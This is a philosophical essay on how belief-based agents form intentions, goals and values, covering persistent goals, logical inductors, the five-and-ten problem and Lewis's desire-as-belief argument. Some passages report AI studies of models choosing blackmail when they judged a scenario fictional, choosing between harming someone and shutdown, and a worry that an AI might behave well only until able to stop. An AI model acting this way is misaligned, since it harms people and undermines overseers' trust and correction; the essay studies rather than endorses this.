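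Persistent goals were meant to handle expected side effects better. In Cohen and Levesque's example, a woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. Suppose she then learns that the dentist uses a new anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain, and pain disappears from some of her chosen timelines. She has dropped the goal before feeling any pain or coming to believe that she never will, so the goal wasn't persistent and she was never committed to it.

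Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the woman's belief changes. If she always believes that fillings hurt, then pain stays on all her chosen timelines until she feels it, and it meets every condition for a persistent goal. The children's deaths are likewise a persistent goal for Strategic Bomber if nothing before the raid makes him doubt that they will die. Since he also believes that his bombs will kill them, he intends their deaths under the definition of intending an outcome.

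I think the failure occurs because Bratman's test concerns what the bombers would do if someone evacuated the school, while the persistence condition concerns what happens on the actual timeline, where nobody evacuates it.

Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by reversing the direction of realism. For every tree the agent considers possible, she must have chosen a tree that is the same but with some branches removed. She may also choose trees that match none she considers possible. The dental patient can therefore choose a tree on which the filling is painless, even though she believes all fillings hurt. A goal must hold on every chosen tree, so pain isn't one of her goals, however firmly she expects it.

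This blocks the unwanted inference in every case. It explains less than it seems to, though, because the logic allows a chosen tree without the pain but doesn't determine when there is one. A modeller who already knows that Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the deaths can give him a tree on which the children survive. The preference distribution C in active inference has the same weakness.

Other repairs change the meaning of GOAL more radically. Meyer and colleagues describe one by Su and others that replaces the set of chosen timelines with a structure in which wanting p and believing that p implies q no longer commits the agent to wanting q. But the agent can then want p and q together without wanting p. For example, Ruth could have the goal of having lunch with her mother and arriving on time, without having the goal of having lunch with her mother.

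### Singh's criticisms

Munindar Singh published the best-known criticisms of Cohen and Levesque's theory in 1992. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) answers three of them.

One criticism of Cohen and Levesque's theory concerns a theorem that links persistent goals to outcomes. They assume that nobody pursues a goal forever. So if Ruth has a persistent goal, she will eventually drop it, and by then she must have believed either that she had achieved it or that she never would. If she never comes to believe that she never will, and is never wrong in believing that she has, it follows that she achieves it. Singh objects that the proof doesn't require her to do anything. If her goal were to be at her mother's table, she could lie in bed and the theorem would still guarantee her arrival, as long as the premises held.

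Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents don't put things off forever. Under it, if events haven't ruled out an agent's persistent goal, she eventually forms an intention, together with a plan she believes will work. This excludes the case of Ruth lying in bed and waiting. But the assumption only states that commitment leads to action, and we might expect a theory of intention to explain why it does.

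Singh also objects that the definitions don't let an agent intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having just done it, and a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has just swung it, so he can't yet intend to swing it again. Creel and colleagues reply that he intends a result with each swing. He means the next swing to cut deeper, just as a person who rings an alarm a second time means to warn whoever is within earshot now. They conclude that nobody should intend an action for its own sake. This seems too strong, since a child on a trampoline may jump again only because she likes jumping. They could probably handle this case by counting "she has jumped once more" as the result of the next jump.

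Singh's remaining criticism is about having several intentions at once. Suppose Ruth intends to buy flowers and post a letter on her way to the station, and will decide on the order when she sees the queues. The original definition requires her to believe, just before she starts, that a particular sequence of actions is about to happen, but she doesn't know the sequence yet. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention from a strong one. A weak intention is a persistent goal of doing something with a certain result, and Ruth can have many of these without knowing how she will combine them. A strong intention adds the belief that she is now carrying out a plan that will produce that result.

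The revised theory partly accommodates both sides of the philosophical dispute by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. Bratman's cyclist has a weak intention to stop at the bookshop, which doesn't require him to believe that he will. A strong intention includes the belief that one will succeed, much as Velleman held. This makes strong intentions rare. Davidson's man with the carbon copies lacks one even while pressing on his pen, because he doubts that the tenth copy will be legible.

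Singh, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, also asks for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents. Cohen and Levesque's logic is poorly suited to providing one because its agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Bratman thought people need intentions partly because they can't work everything out at the time of action. That reason doesn't apply to these agents, so coordination is the only reason they would need intentions.

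A last set of objections concerns goals whose outcome the agent will never learn. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin argue, in work that Meyer and colleagues describe, that an agent aims to believe that p is true and not just for p to be true, because otherwise she would never be in a position to stop. If a general is sure that he will never find out whether his message arrived, its arrival can't be his goal on their definition. This makes sense for a robot that needs to know when to move on to its next task, but it fits people less well, since many make wills even though they won't live to see them carried out.

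### Intentions in a database

Yoav Shoham proposed a different approach in "Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective" (2009). He imagines a planner that stores its beliefs and intentions in a database. Each intention is an action with a time, such as "board the 9:10 on Sunday". The planner adds beliefs and intentions, and the database keeps the intentions consistent with one another and with the beliefs.

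Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the agent to do it, and postconditions, which hold once she has done it. To board the 9:10, Ruth needs a ticket and a train that runs. Afterwards she will be on her way to her mother's town. Once the planner adds the intention, the database treats the postconditions as true, so the planner can plan her walk from the station there. It only checks that the preconditions are consistent with her beliefs, without treating them as true, because intending to catch a train doesn't make it run. If she has no ticket yet, the planner has to add an intention to buy one.

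In this setting an intention functions as a belief about a future action, and the other entries rely on it as they rely on the timetable. But mixing such beliefs with ordinary ones in the database would cause a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. Little Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley intends to save her. He believes that he will do as he intends, so he infers that she will be safe. He then concludes that she doesn't need saving and drops the intention.

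"Joint Revision of Belief and Intention" (2010), by Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham, formally distinguishes beliefs that don't depend on the agent's plans from beliefs that hold only on the assumption that she carries out her intended actions. Dudley's belief that Nell is in danger doesn't depend on his plan, but his belief that she will be safe assumes that he carries it out. The danger is his reason for the intention, so her expected safety gives him no grounds to drop the intention. When an agent gives up an intention, she also gives up the beliefs that depended on it. The paper also gives rules for how beliefs and intentions should change together.

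Marc van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, developed the approach further in "Intention as Commitment toward Time" (2020). They count an agent's beliefs and intentions as coherent if she considers it possible to carry out all her intended actions together, with their preconditions met. It isn't enough for each action to be possible separately. If Ruth has £20, she can afford either a £15 ticket or £10 flowers, but she can't coherently intend to buy both. An agent remains committed to her intended actions for as long as her beliefs and intentions stay coherent.

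The separation lets a belief-based agent such as Ruth plan around her action beliefs without counting them as evidence about the trains. It also explains why she can be confident that she will be at lunch while knowing that her confidence depends on her own plan. But the database checks only for coherence. It would accept "stay in bed until noon on Sunday" as readily as "board the 9:10", and Shoham leaves the choice between them to the planner.

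## Values as goals that last

Ruth's planner could use her values to choose between the 9:10 and a morning in bed. In a belief-based agent, values have to come from goals, and the natural proposal is to define a value as a goal that lasts.

### How long, and in what circumstances

G(t, s) is the set of goals an agent has at time t in situation s, where s includes any evidence the agent has received. A goal g is a value, relative to a time interval T and a range of situations S, if g belongs to G(t, s) for every t in T and every s in S. Whether a goal counts as a value therefore depends on T and S, though people seldom mention either when they talk about somebody's values.

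Suppose Ruth's current goals are to have lunch with her mother on Sunday, earn money and tell the truth. She would stop working if she inherited a fortune, and she would lie to a violent man who came looking for her friend.

| Times and situations | Sunday lunch | Earning money | Telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From now until Sunday, as things turn out | A value | A value | A value |
| The next ten years, as things turn out | Not a value | A value | A value |
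| The same ten years, and also what she would do with an inheritance | Not a value | Not a value | A value |
| All of these, and also what she would do with the violent man at her door | Not a value | Not a value | Not a value |

Widening the range of times T or situations S can remove values but never add them. If T is a single moment and S is the actual situation, every goal is a value. If T is all of time and S includes every conceivable situation, including brain injuries, probably no goal is a value. The agent's beliefs don't determine a sensible range between these extremes. Limiting S to situations that actually arise makes values depend too much on luck, because someone who was never tempted to lie would count as valuing honesty as much as someone who would have resisted. If the definition said "nearly every" instead of "every", a person who lied once in forty years could still count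 as valuing honesty, but someone would have to choose how many lies are too many.

The answer also depends on the definition of a goal. Vazquez Nuñez requires a goal to be likely, so Ruth can lose a value just when it comes under strain. Suppose she quarrels with her brother and thinks that even if she tries to make peace, they have only a 20 percent chance of being close again. Being close to him is then too unlikely to be a goal, so it isn't a value over any interval that includes the quarrel. Ngo's definition avoids this problem because it allows unlikely goals.

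Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until she believes it achieved or impossible. This definition is too weak to account for lasting values, because a value such as honesty is never completed. Their logic requires an agent with a persistent goal to believe that the goal is not yet true, so if Ruth believes that she is honest, being honest can't be a persistent goal of hers. She could instead have the goal of going her whole life without lying, but after a single lie she would know that this is impossible and could drop the goal. Someone who values honesty would still try not to lie again.

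Ruth could also have a separate persistent goal for each conversation, such as telling a friend the truth about his novel. She would drop each goal once she achieved it, but the logic doesn't require her to adopt a new one the next time somebody asks her opinion. Her honesty must be whatever keeps producing these goals, so it is more like a rule for choosing goals in each situation than a goal itself.

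### Biases that produce goals

The 2026 sequence on logical induction offers inductive biases as a candidate for that rule. In the September post, Vazquez Nuñez describes them as systematic patterns in how an agent's goals vary over time. The post uses the words "preferences", "character" and "identity" more than "values", but the belief-based sense of "value" requires a pattern that persists while particular goals change. The post's tentative definitions of an inductive bias differ slightly, but it is roughly a rule, not dictated by evidence, about which hypotheses a reasoner explores or discards first.

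Garrabrant and colleagues treat a logical inductor's credences as market prices. The inductor's bias comes from the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, since earlier traders get bigger budgets. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* points out that all but finitely many traders have a negligible amount to spend. The algorithm produces a logical inductor whatever the order, so two inductors can meet the same standard of rationality and still have different characters.

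On most questions, the order eventually stops mattering. For example, a trader that keeps betting against theorems loses its money. A bias can last forever only if the evidence never counts against it. Beliefs about the agent's own actions are good candidates for such a bias, because holding them can make them true.

Vazquez Nuñez applies the same idea to language models. A model trained only to predict text will continue almost any character's speech, so it has no stable preferences of its own. Further training biases it toward some continuations. The July post discusses a study by Google DeepMind researchers in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. The model avoided the unethical option when it thought the scenario was a trap, but when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation, it might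 conclude that the unethical option was expected. Behaving ethically was therefore not a value of the model across all these situations. Vazquez Nuñez concludes that such models still lack solid biases. The evidence for this is weak, though, because an agent with perfectly stable values might also see no harm in blackmail it believes is fictional.

The July post also describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a goal and a choice between harming someone and being shut down. Changing the model's description of its own identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal. This fits the idea that goals depend on something more general. But the researchers changed the identity by rewriting the model's instructions, so they may only have found that the model's goals vary with its situation.

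### Taking the five for good

Scott Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem uses a logical inductor instead of a proof search. The agent's utility is the number of dollars divided by ten, so it gets 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. Each day, the agent uses the inductor to estimate its expected utility given that it takes the five and given that it takes the ten. It takes the five if the estimate for the five is higher, and otherwise takes the ten.

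Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the five every day, though one would expect it to learn to take the ten. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to keep the expected utility of the five near 0.5 and that of the ten near 0. The agent takes the five and gets 0.5, as the trader predicted. Bets about the ten are conditional on the agent taking it, so they are void and everyone gets their stakes back. Poorer traders may know that the ten is worth 1, but they can't move the price much, and their bets about the ten never pay. The rich trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

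The false belief about the ten can be very cheap to maintain. Suppose the inductor's credence that the agent will take the ten is 0.001. A share that pays the agent's utility if it takes the ten, and nothing otherwise, should then cost $0.001. If the rich trader holds the share's price at $0.00001, the expected utility given the ten is 0.00001 divided by 0.001, or 0.01, far below 0.5. A mispricing of less than a tenth of a cent is therefore enough to determine what the agent does. Because the agent never takes the ten, no trader can make an unlimited profit by correcting the price.

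Vazquez Nuñez sees this agent as having a strong built-in preference for the five. On this view, a utility function that ranks the ten higher doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, and listing the traders in a different order is enough to get an agent that takes the ten. This argument has some force, because a belief-based agent has no separate utility function for its choice to violate. All of its predictions about what actually happens are accurate, and nothing it will ever observe would make it switch. We would eventually conclude that a person preferred fives if she knew what each was worth and still took a five over a ten every day of her life.

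But Garrabrant's agent doesn't know what each is worth. It takes the five because it expects almost nothing from the ten, and decision theorists who call this an error have a good case. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. We could find out by telling him what is in it. Garrabrant's agent resembles the man who wants tuna, because its program compares expected utilities and it would take the ten if someone convinced it that the ten is worth 1.

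One would have to delete that comparison from the program to get an agent that really prefers the five. A rich trader could then bid up the price of "I will take the five", and the agent's body would act on the belief. Learning that the ten is worth more would not by itself change this agent's behaviour. It seems fair to call its choice a preference, since the choice frustrates nothing else in the agent. The two readings therefore fit different agents, and the example as Garrabrant wrote it supports the decision theorists' reading.

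The bets about the ten are void, so no trader gets rich by opposing the five, and the agent never discovers its mistake. Vazquez Nuñez's answer for cases like Owen's, that wealthy traders who oppose the choice might eventually win, therefore doesn't help here. Dean is in a similar position. He stays up late because he doubts that his future selves will work hard, and since he never goes to bed early, he never finds out whether they would. It would be odd to conclude that staying up late is one of his values.

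Garrabrant considers a remedy in which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. The agent then sometimes takes the ten, and the rich trader loses money each time, so the agent learns to take the ten on all but a fraction ε of days. However, the agent must also occasionally try actions that may be disastrous.

Exploration can also lead the agent to a worse policy. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the money it takes plus $100 times the inductor's credence that it will take the five. If it always takes the five, it gets about $105. But on any given day the credence is already fixed, so taking the ten pays $5 more. The agent finds this out by exploring and switches to the ten. The credence then falls, and the agent ends up with about $10. Its beliefs about the two actions are accurate throughout, but it would have earned more with a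 bias towards the five.

### Habits, money, scorpions and a change of heart

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. If he makes such predictions for forty years and is right, then "my reviews go unwritten" is a goal by Vazquez Nuñez's definition, as Owen's relapse was, and since it lasts, it is one of his values. Hieronymi contrasts him with people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Their predictions may be just as confident and accurate as his, so the definition applies to both in the same way.

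Ngo's *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* suggests that the professor lacks a belief people need in order to act on a good idea: that they are people who act on good ideas. This explains why he never starts the review, but we could conclude that he values writing it only if we gave his opinion of the idea more weight than his prediction about himself.

Considering a wider range of evidence stops some bad habits from counting as values. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. If S includes his learning the truth, smoking is not one of his values. But many people know the truth and smoke anyway, and the wider range makes no difference for them. A better test of whether such a smoker values smoking is whether he feels relieved when the shop is closed or walks to the next one.

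Many people have the goal of earning money for most of their working lives, but only because of what money buys. Ngo's earlier post *Value systematization* defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable in themselves, goals as outcomes that instantiate values, and strategies as ways of achieving goals. Agents typically discard a strategy once it stops being useful. Ngo doubts that motivations divide cleanly into these kinds, and he uses "goals" to cover the blurry area between ends and means.

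De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for separating an outcome's usefulness from its worth in itself:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the expected value the agent gets from x if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't. Suppose a salary raises Ruth's chance of a comfortable old age from 0.5 to 0.9, and she values a comfortable old age 100 points more than a poor one. The impact of the salary is then 40. If she inherits a fortune and her chance is 0.95 with or without the salary, its impact is 0, and only r(salary) is left. She then stops working, so r(salary) must be small for her.

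The inheritance in the table serves the same purpose without r. It removes the reason for earning money, so we can check whether the goal survives. This method is better for a belief-based agent, because the agent's beliefs don't supply r. But whoever chooses S must include a situation in which each means stops being useful, which requires already knowing what it is a means to.

People also have values they never act on. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to act on this. On a normal night, the absence of scorpions is very likely but doesn't depend on anything he does, so it isn't a goal. It becomes one only when a scorpion appears, so it doesn't last across any ordinary range of situations. His own account allows for such values because it defines how much a person values an outcome by how she would judge it if she encountered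 it. It also explains how he can be confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from more basic things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

Treating a value as a rule, such as "if there is a scorpion, get it out", covers both this case and honesty. But any behaviour, however erratic, follows some rule. If Ruth were kind to her mother on even dates and cruel on odd ones, a rule would describe that too. The rules that count as values must therefore be simple in some sense, and Vazquez Nuñez doesn't yet say how to measure simplicity.

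Whether a change of heart counts as losing a value depends on what S includes. Suppose a man eats meat happily for thirty years, then reads a description of a slaughterhouse and never eats meat again. If S includes his reading the description, eating meat was never one of his values. If S leaves that out, eating meat was a value and he lost it, even though his beliefs and behaviour are the same in both cases.

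The definition also makes his new value depend on the future. A second convert might have the same beliefs in January but go back to eating meat in March. Over the whole year, only the man who persisted had a value, although we couldn't have known this in January by examining either of them. One could ask instead whether the resolution would last through a stated range of temptations. Ngo's former alcoholic, who builds his identity around being sober, seems to understand that sincerity alone doesn't guarantee that a resolution will last.

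### Is it trivial that values are stable?

If values are by definition the goals that last, it may seem empty to say that an agent's values are stable. The argument runs:

1. A value is a goal that an agent keeps throughout T and S.
2. An agent's values are stable through a class of changes if it has the same values afterwards as before.
3. The changes in question fall within T and S.
4. If one of these changes removes a goal, that goal was therefore never a value.
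5. So every agent's values are stable through these changes, whatever the agent is like.

Suppose Max takes up a new ambition every Monday and drops it by Friday. None of these ambitions lasts long enough to count as a value, so over a year he has no values to lose. His values are perfectly stable in the argument's sense, even though his goals change too often for anyone to rely on him.

One way out is to deny the third premise. If S covers only ordinary observations, the goals that survive everything Emmy observes may or may not survive her rewriting her own program. A theorem showing that they would survive could be informative, as long as the range of changes used to define her values is separate from the range over which they are shown to be stable.

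A more general reply is that, even if lasting goals last by definition, we can still ask which of an agent's present goals will last. Ruth's closeness to her family and Max's current ambition are both goals today, and we can predict different futures for them. This reply seems right, but it makes the word "value" unnecessary. It also suggests that a useful theory would look for something in the agent now that explains why a goal will last.

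The order of an inductor's traders is a present feature of this kind. It never changes, but only because nothing in the algorithm can change it. A trader's wealth can change, but the trader that favours the five keeps its money because the agent never tests its claim about the ten. A goal may likewise last because the agent never meets evidence against it, rather than because the agent would still want it after seeing such evidence.

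### Three rival accounts

The rival accounts start with how people acquire values. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, proposes that a person looks at what she has done, asks what a coherent agent who did those things would have been trying to achieve, and adopts that as a goal. The process starts from inborn tendencies such as hunger and an interest in faces. The goals she adopts shape what she does next, which gives her more to interpret.

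Benson-Tilsen points to research in which people who had first agreed to put up a small sign were much more likely to accept a big, ugly one with a similar message. After taking a step towards an aim, they may have concluded that it mattered to them. Similarly, someone who has spent years earning money as a means to other things might conclude that money is what she cares about. He admits that the evidence is mixed, since people sometimes treat a good deed as a licence for a bad one. Some of the idea's predictions differ from those of rival explanations. For example, if people only wanted to look principled, they would be much less likely to keep to their adopted values when nobody was watching.

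Benson-Tilsen's account is close to the belief-based picture, because a person's belief about what they are like helps to make itself true. It also explains why goals last, since each round of behaviour confirms the interpretation that produced it. But it leaves open how people choose among interpretations, which matters for bad habits. For example, Professor Procrastinate's record fits the goal of avoiding writing reviews, yet in forty years he has not adopted that goal.

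John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people learn about their values much as they learn about anything else. They say the brain models the world as if it contained "my values", and treats reward, such as the pleasure of a taste, as evidence about them. In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises his estimate again without feeling anything. He then reflects that people have an inborn aversion to eating insects, and partly discounts his disgust.

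The last step is ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Suppose he assigns probability 0.3 to the dish conflicting with his values and, independently, 0.5 to his having the inborn aversion, and that he feels disgust exactly when at least one of these is true. Feeling disgust raises the probability of a conflict to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. Learning that he has the aversion returns it to 0.3.

On this account, a person can be wrong about her values all her life. A smoker can attribute his pleasure to nicotine and conclude that he never valued smoking, however long he has smoked. A definition based on lasting goals does not allow for such a mistake. But it is less clear what the smoker would be right or wrong about. Wentworth compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still predict how the picture will change, and if half the screen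 turns blue, she will blame the television. One critic objected that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the television failed or the apple turned blue. Wentworth accepts that even complete data may leave some uncertainty about a person's values, but thinks the idea can still be useful for prediction. Another critic said that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed his values, not discovered them. The same question arises about the man who gave up meat, and here too the answer seems to depend on how one chooses to describe him.

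In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent's values change as it thinks about them. Systematization means learning to represent existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. For example, someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may become an environmentalist, and a utilitarian reduces most of morality to welfare. Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against preserving the values and goals they already have, which he calls conservatism. Values can also become narrower, as when a person who cares about doing good comes to care mainly about one cause.

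Systematization is a problem for the idea that a value is a goal that lasts, because it can preserve most of an agent's goals while changing which of them are ends and which are means. Suppose Ruth used to tell the truth for its own sake and now tells it because honesty earns trust. She has told the truth in every situation she has met, so across those situations her value has lasted, but she will lie the first time a lie would earn more trust. Ngo worries that AI systems could change in the same way. An AI that began by valuing good behaviour might come to treat it as a means to something else, and behave exactly as before until it was in a position to stop.

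## What becomes of preferences

Ruth tells the truth whether she values honesty for itself or only for the trust it earns. The two cases differ in whether she ranks being honest but distrusted above or below lying but being trusted. The standard model starts with such a ranking, but a belief-based agent has only credences, so any ranking has to come from them.

An agent's final credences reveal very little about its preferences. Once Ruth is certain that she will take the 9:10 train, an observer who knows her credences knows which option she takes, but not whether she would have driven or stayed in bed if there had been no train.

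### The limit of vanishing drives

Ngo suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit where a belief web's drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence. The drives then no longer distort the agent's beliefs about the world, but he expects them to still affect its credences about its own actions. He says we might then be able to define the agent's utility function by the choices it makes in this limit.

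Ngo credits the idea to the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences". (In algebra, a quantity is nilpotent if some power of it is zero, even if the quantity itself is not.) As Ngo remembers it, Davidad first described a distribution of preferences that moves closer and closer to the distribution of beliefs. He later suggested dropping the preference distribution and keeping only the direction in which preferences pull each credence.

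Ngo gives no equations for the limit, but a small example shows how it could work. Suppose Ruth can get to lunch by train or by bus. Her evidence supports a 0.9 chance of arriving on time by train and a 0.85 chance by bus, but the evidence about the bus is weak because she has rarely taken it. A drive of strength d pushes up her credence that she will arrive on time. Evidence pulls each conditional credence back with a force equal to 100 times its displacement for the train and 8 times its displacement for the bus. No evidence pulls back her credence about which one she will take.

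If she expects to take the bus, the drive raises her credence that the bus will be on time to 0.85 + d/8. When d is 1, this is 0.975, which is higher than the 0.9 for the train, so the drive keeps her on the bus. She settles on the worse option because she knows less about it and can more easily fool herself. When d is below 0.4, her raised credence is below 0.9 and the drive pushes her towards the train. As d approaches zero, her credences approach the ones her evidence supports, and she still takes the train.

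The limit therefore determines the order of the two options, but not how much she prefers the train. If the bus had been on time only one day in ten, she would have made the same choice.

Gambles can supply the missing information, as they do in the standard theory. Suppose Ruth ranks arriving on time above staying at home, and staying at home above arriving late. If she is indifferent between staying at home and a journey with a one-in-six chance of arriving on time, then the utility of staying at home is one sixth of the way from that of arriving late to that of arriving on time. This agrees with her original utilities of 10, 5 and 4. But an observer can learn this only by knowing what she would do if offered such journeys.

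When several drives are at work, they have to shrink by the same factor. If Ruth's drive towards lunch is twice as strong as her drive towards sleep, dividing both by 100 preserves the ratio. Dividing the lunch drive by 10,000 and the sleep drive by 100 would make the sleep drive fifty times as strong as the lunch drive, and she would sleep instead of going to lunch.

Even a complete ranking may not determine how strong the preferences are. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory is the closest to the belief-based picture, because it treats acts as propositions and ranks them along with all other propositions. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that its value function is unique only up to a fractional linear transformation, so for suitable constants, (aV + b)/(cV + d) can represent the same ranking as V if the credences change to match. For example, someone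 who gives sun and rain on Sunday credences of 0.5 each and values them at 1 and −1 has the same ranking as someone who gives them credences of 0.75 and 0.25 and values them at 2/3 and −2.

One remedy is to add preferences among conditionals, such as "if it rains, I will drive". *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* proves that a rational ranking of conditionals determines a unique probability function, and determines desirabilities except for the choice of scale. Another remedy is available for a belief-based agent, whose credences are known from the start. Once these are fixed, the agent's preferences determine its values except for the zero point and the unit.

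Drives don't act on options that the agent never considers. If Ruth has never heard of the ferry, she has no credence that she will take it, so a drive has no credence to raise. Asking what she would do if someone told her about it is asking about an agent with different beliefs.

Habits cause more trouble because, as in the race example, a drive too weak to distort Ruth's beliefs is also too weak to overcome her record. Someone who has driven to lunch every month for ten years would, in the limit, keep driving whatever her drives favoured, and the recovered utility function would rank driving first.

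### Wanting as believing good

Preferences might instead come from a further class of beliefs, those about what would be good. On this view, wanting something is just believing that it would be good, and preferring one thing to another is believing more firmly that the first would be good. David Lewis argued against this view in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), defending David Hume's position that no belief, by itself, rationally requires a desire.

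Let C(A) be the agent's credence in A, and let V(A) be how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A° be the proposition that A is good. The simpler argument, from 1996, has four premises:

1. Desire as belief: V(A) = C(A°), both before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Updating: when the agent learns A, her credence in any proposition X becomes C(X | A).
3. Invariance: learning that A is true does not change V(A).
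4. Openness: the agent could learn any proposition to which she gives some credence.

V(A) is the average value of the various ways A could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each given A. Learning A doesn't change those weights, so V(A) stays the same. This invariance may look odd, since people often lose interest in what they already have, but V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be.

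Suppose the agent learns A. By the first two premises, her desire for A is now C(A° | A). By invariance, it is the same as before, when it was C(A°). Therefore

C(A° | A) = C(A°).

In other words, the truth of A must never be evidence for or against its being good. An agent's credences can satisfy this condition at first and violate it after an update. Let A be "Ruth changes jobs", and suppose she gives a credence of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and A° being true or false. C(A°) and C(A° | A) are then both 1/2. Now she learns that at least one of A and A° is true. This rules out one combination and raises her credence in each of the other three to 1/3. C(A°) rises to 2/3, but C(A° | A) is still 1/2. The equation no longer holds, although Ruth updated exactly as the rule requires.

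Weakening the first premise so that the two sides need only be nearly equal, or proportional, doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit explain that either side can be much larger than the other, so these weaker versions fail too.

### Ways out of Lewis's argument

Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* proposed that V(A) equals C(A° | A), the credence that A is good given that A is true. In the example, this stays at 1/2 throughout. According to Campbell's *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017), Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same beliefs would then have to want the same things, a much stronger claim than the one Lewis meant to test.

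Campbell, defending a similar formula, replies that each agent can have its own G, since "everyone has some standard" doesn't imply "everyone has the same standard". This seems right, but it means two agents with identical credences can want different things, because G can be a different proposition for each agent, and an agent's credences don't determine which proposition is its G.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest three replies to Lewis's result. It may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or decision theory may be unable to express the view he attacked. The third is to measure desire by causal decision theory, in which invariance can fail. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take only a closed box, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only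 that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that before choosing, she thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. On the causal theory, taking only that box is worth $500,000 to her. If she then learns that she took only that box, and she trusts the predictor to be right 99 times in 100, the value rises to $990,000, so learning that she did it has changed how much she wants it.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this escape doesn't cover every case. If an agent is certain how her acts affect the world, the causal and evidential theories give the same weights, so Lewis's argument still works in her case. Williams prefers to question the fourth premise. It isn't obvious that anyone could learn a fact about what happens without changing her opinions about what is good, and some propositions may be impossible to learn as one's total evidence.

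Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts from evaluations. They describe a possible world as a factual state paired with an evaluative one, and consider agents whose credence in each pair is the product of their credences in its two parts. For such an agent, learning a fact never changes a credence purely about goodness, so the equation still holds. In the example, Ruth learned that either she will change jobs or it would be good if she did, which mixes fact with evaluation. Bradley and List think it natural that such news should change what she wants. They argue that invariance loses its appeal if facts and evaluations are correlated. For example, a decathlete who is slow but jumps well might prefer scoring that rewards the high jump, and change her mind on learning that she is going to run fast.

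However, the separation makes everyday desires too rigid. Ruth wants the Sunday lunch less when she hears that her mother has flu, but if "the lunch would be good" is independent of the facts, the news can't lower her credence in it. Bradley and List seem aware of this, since they say the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts.

For ordinary propositions, the best answer seems to be the one in Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991): a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. In Ruth's case, the lunch might have a goodness of 1 if her mother is well and 0.2 if her mother is ill. If Ruth's credence that her mother is well is 0.9, she wants the lunch to degree 0.92. When she hears about the flu, the strength of her desire falls to 0.2. Broome shows that the thesis is consistent with decision theory, and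 he thinks Hume's followers should accept it too.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, also attack invariance directly, arguing that it contradicts the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis was using. Hájek and Pettit don't dispute invariance, but suggest that the meaning of "good" may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. A° is then a different proposition after each update, so the argument fails at the outset. Lewis thought this reply too easy, because one can nearly always find some proposition that happens to have the right credence.

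### Does it touch goals as beliefs?

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to Vazquez Nuñez and Ngo's proposal as it stands. The argument is against equating wanting an outcome with believing it good, but the beliefs in their proposal are about what will happen and what the agent will do. The argument also requires a quantity V(A) that obeys the averaging rule, and their definition of goals as likely outcomes that depend on the agent's beliefs about its actions doesn't supply one.

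How much Ruth wants an outcome can't simply be her credence that it will happen, although that is the most obvious way to supply the quantity. It would amount to Lewis's first premise with A itself in place of A°, and the equation would become C(A | A) = C(A). The left side is always 1, so she would already have to be certain of anything she could ever learn. The idea is also unattractive because people don't want rain in proportion to how firmly they expect it.

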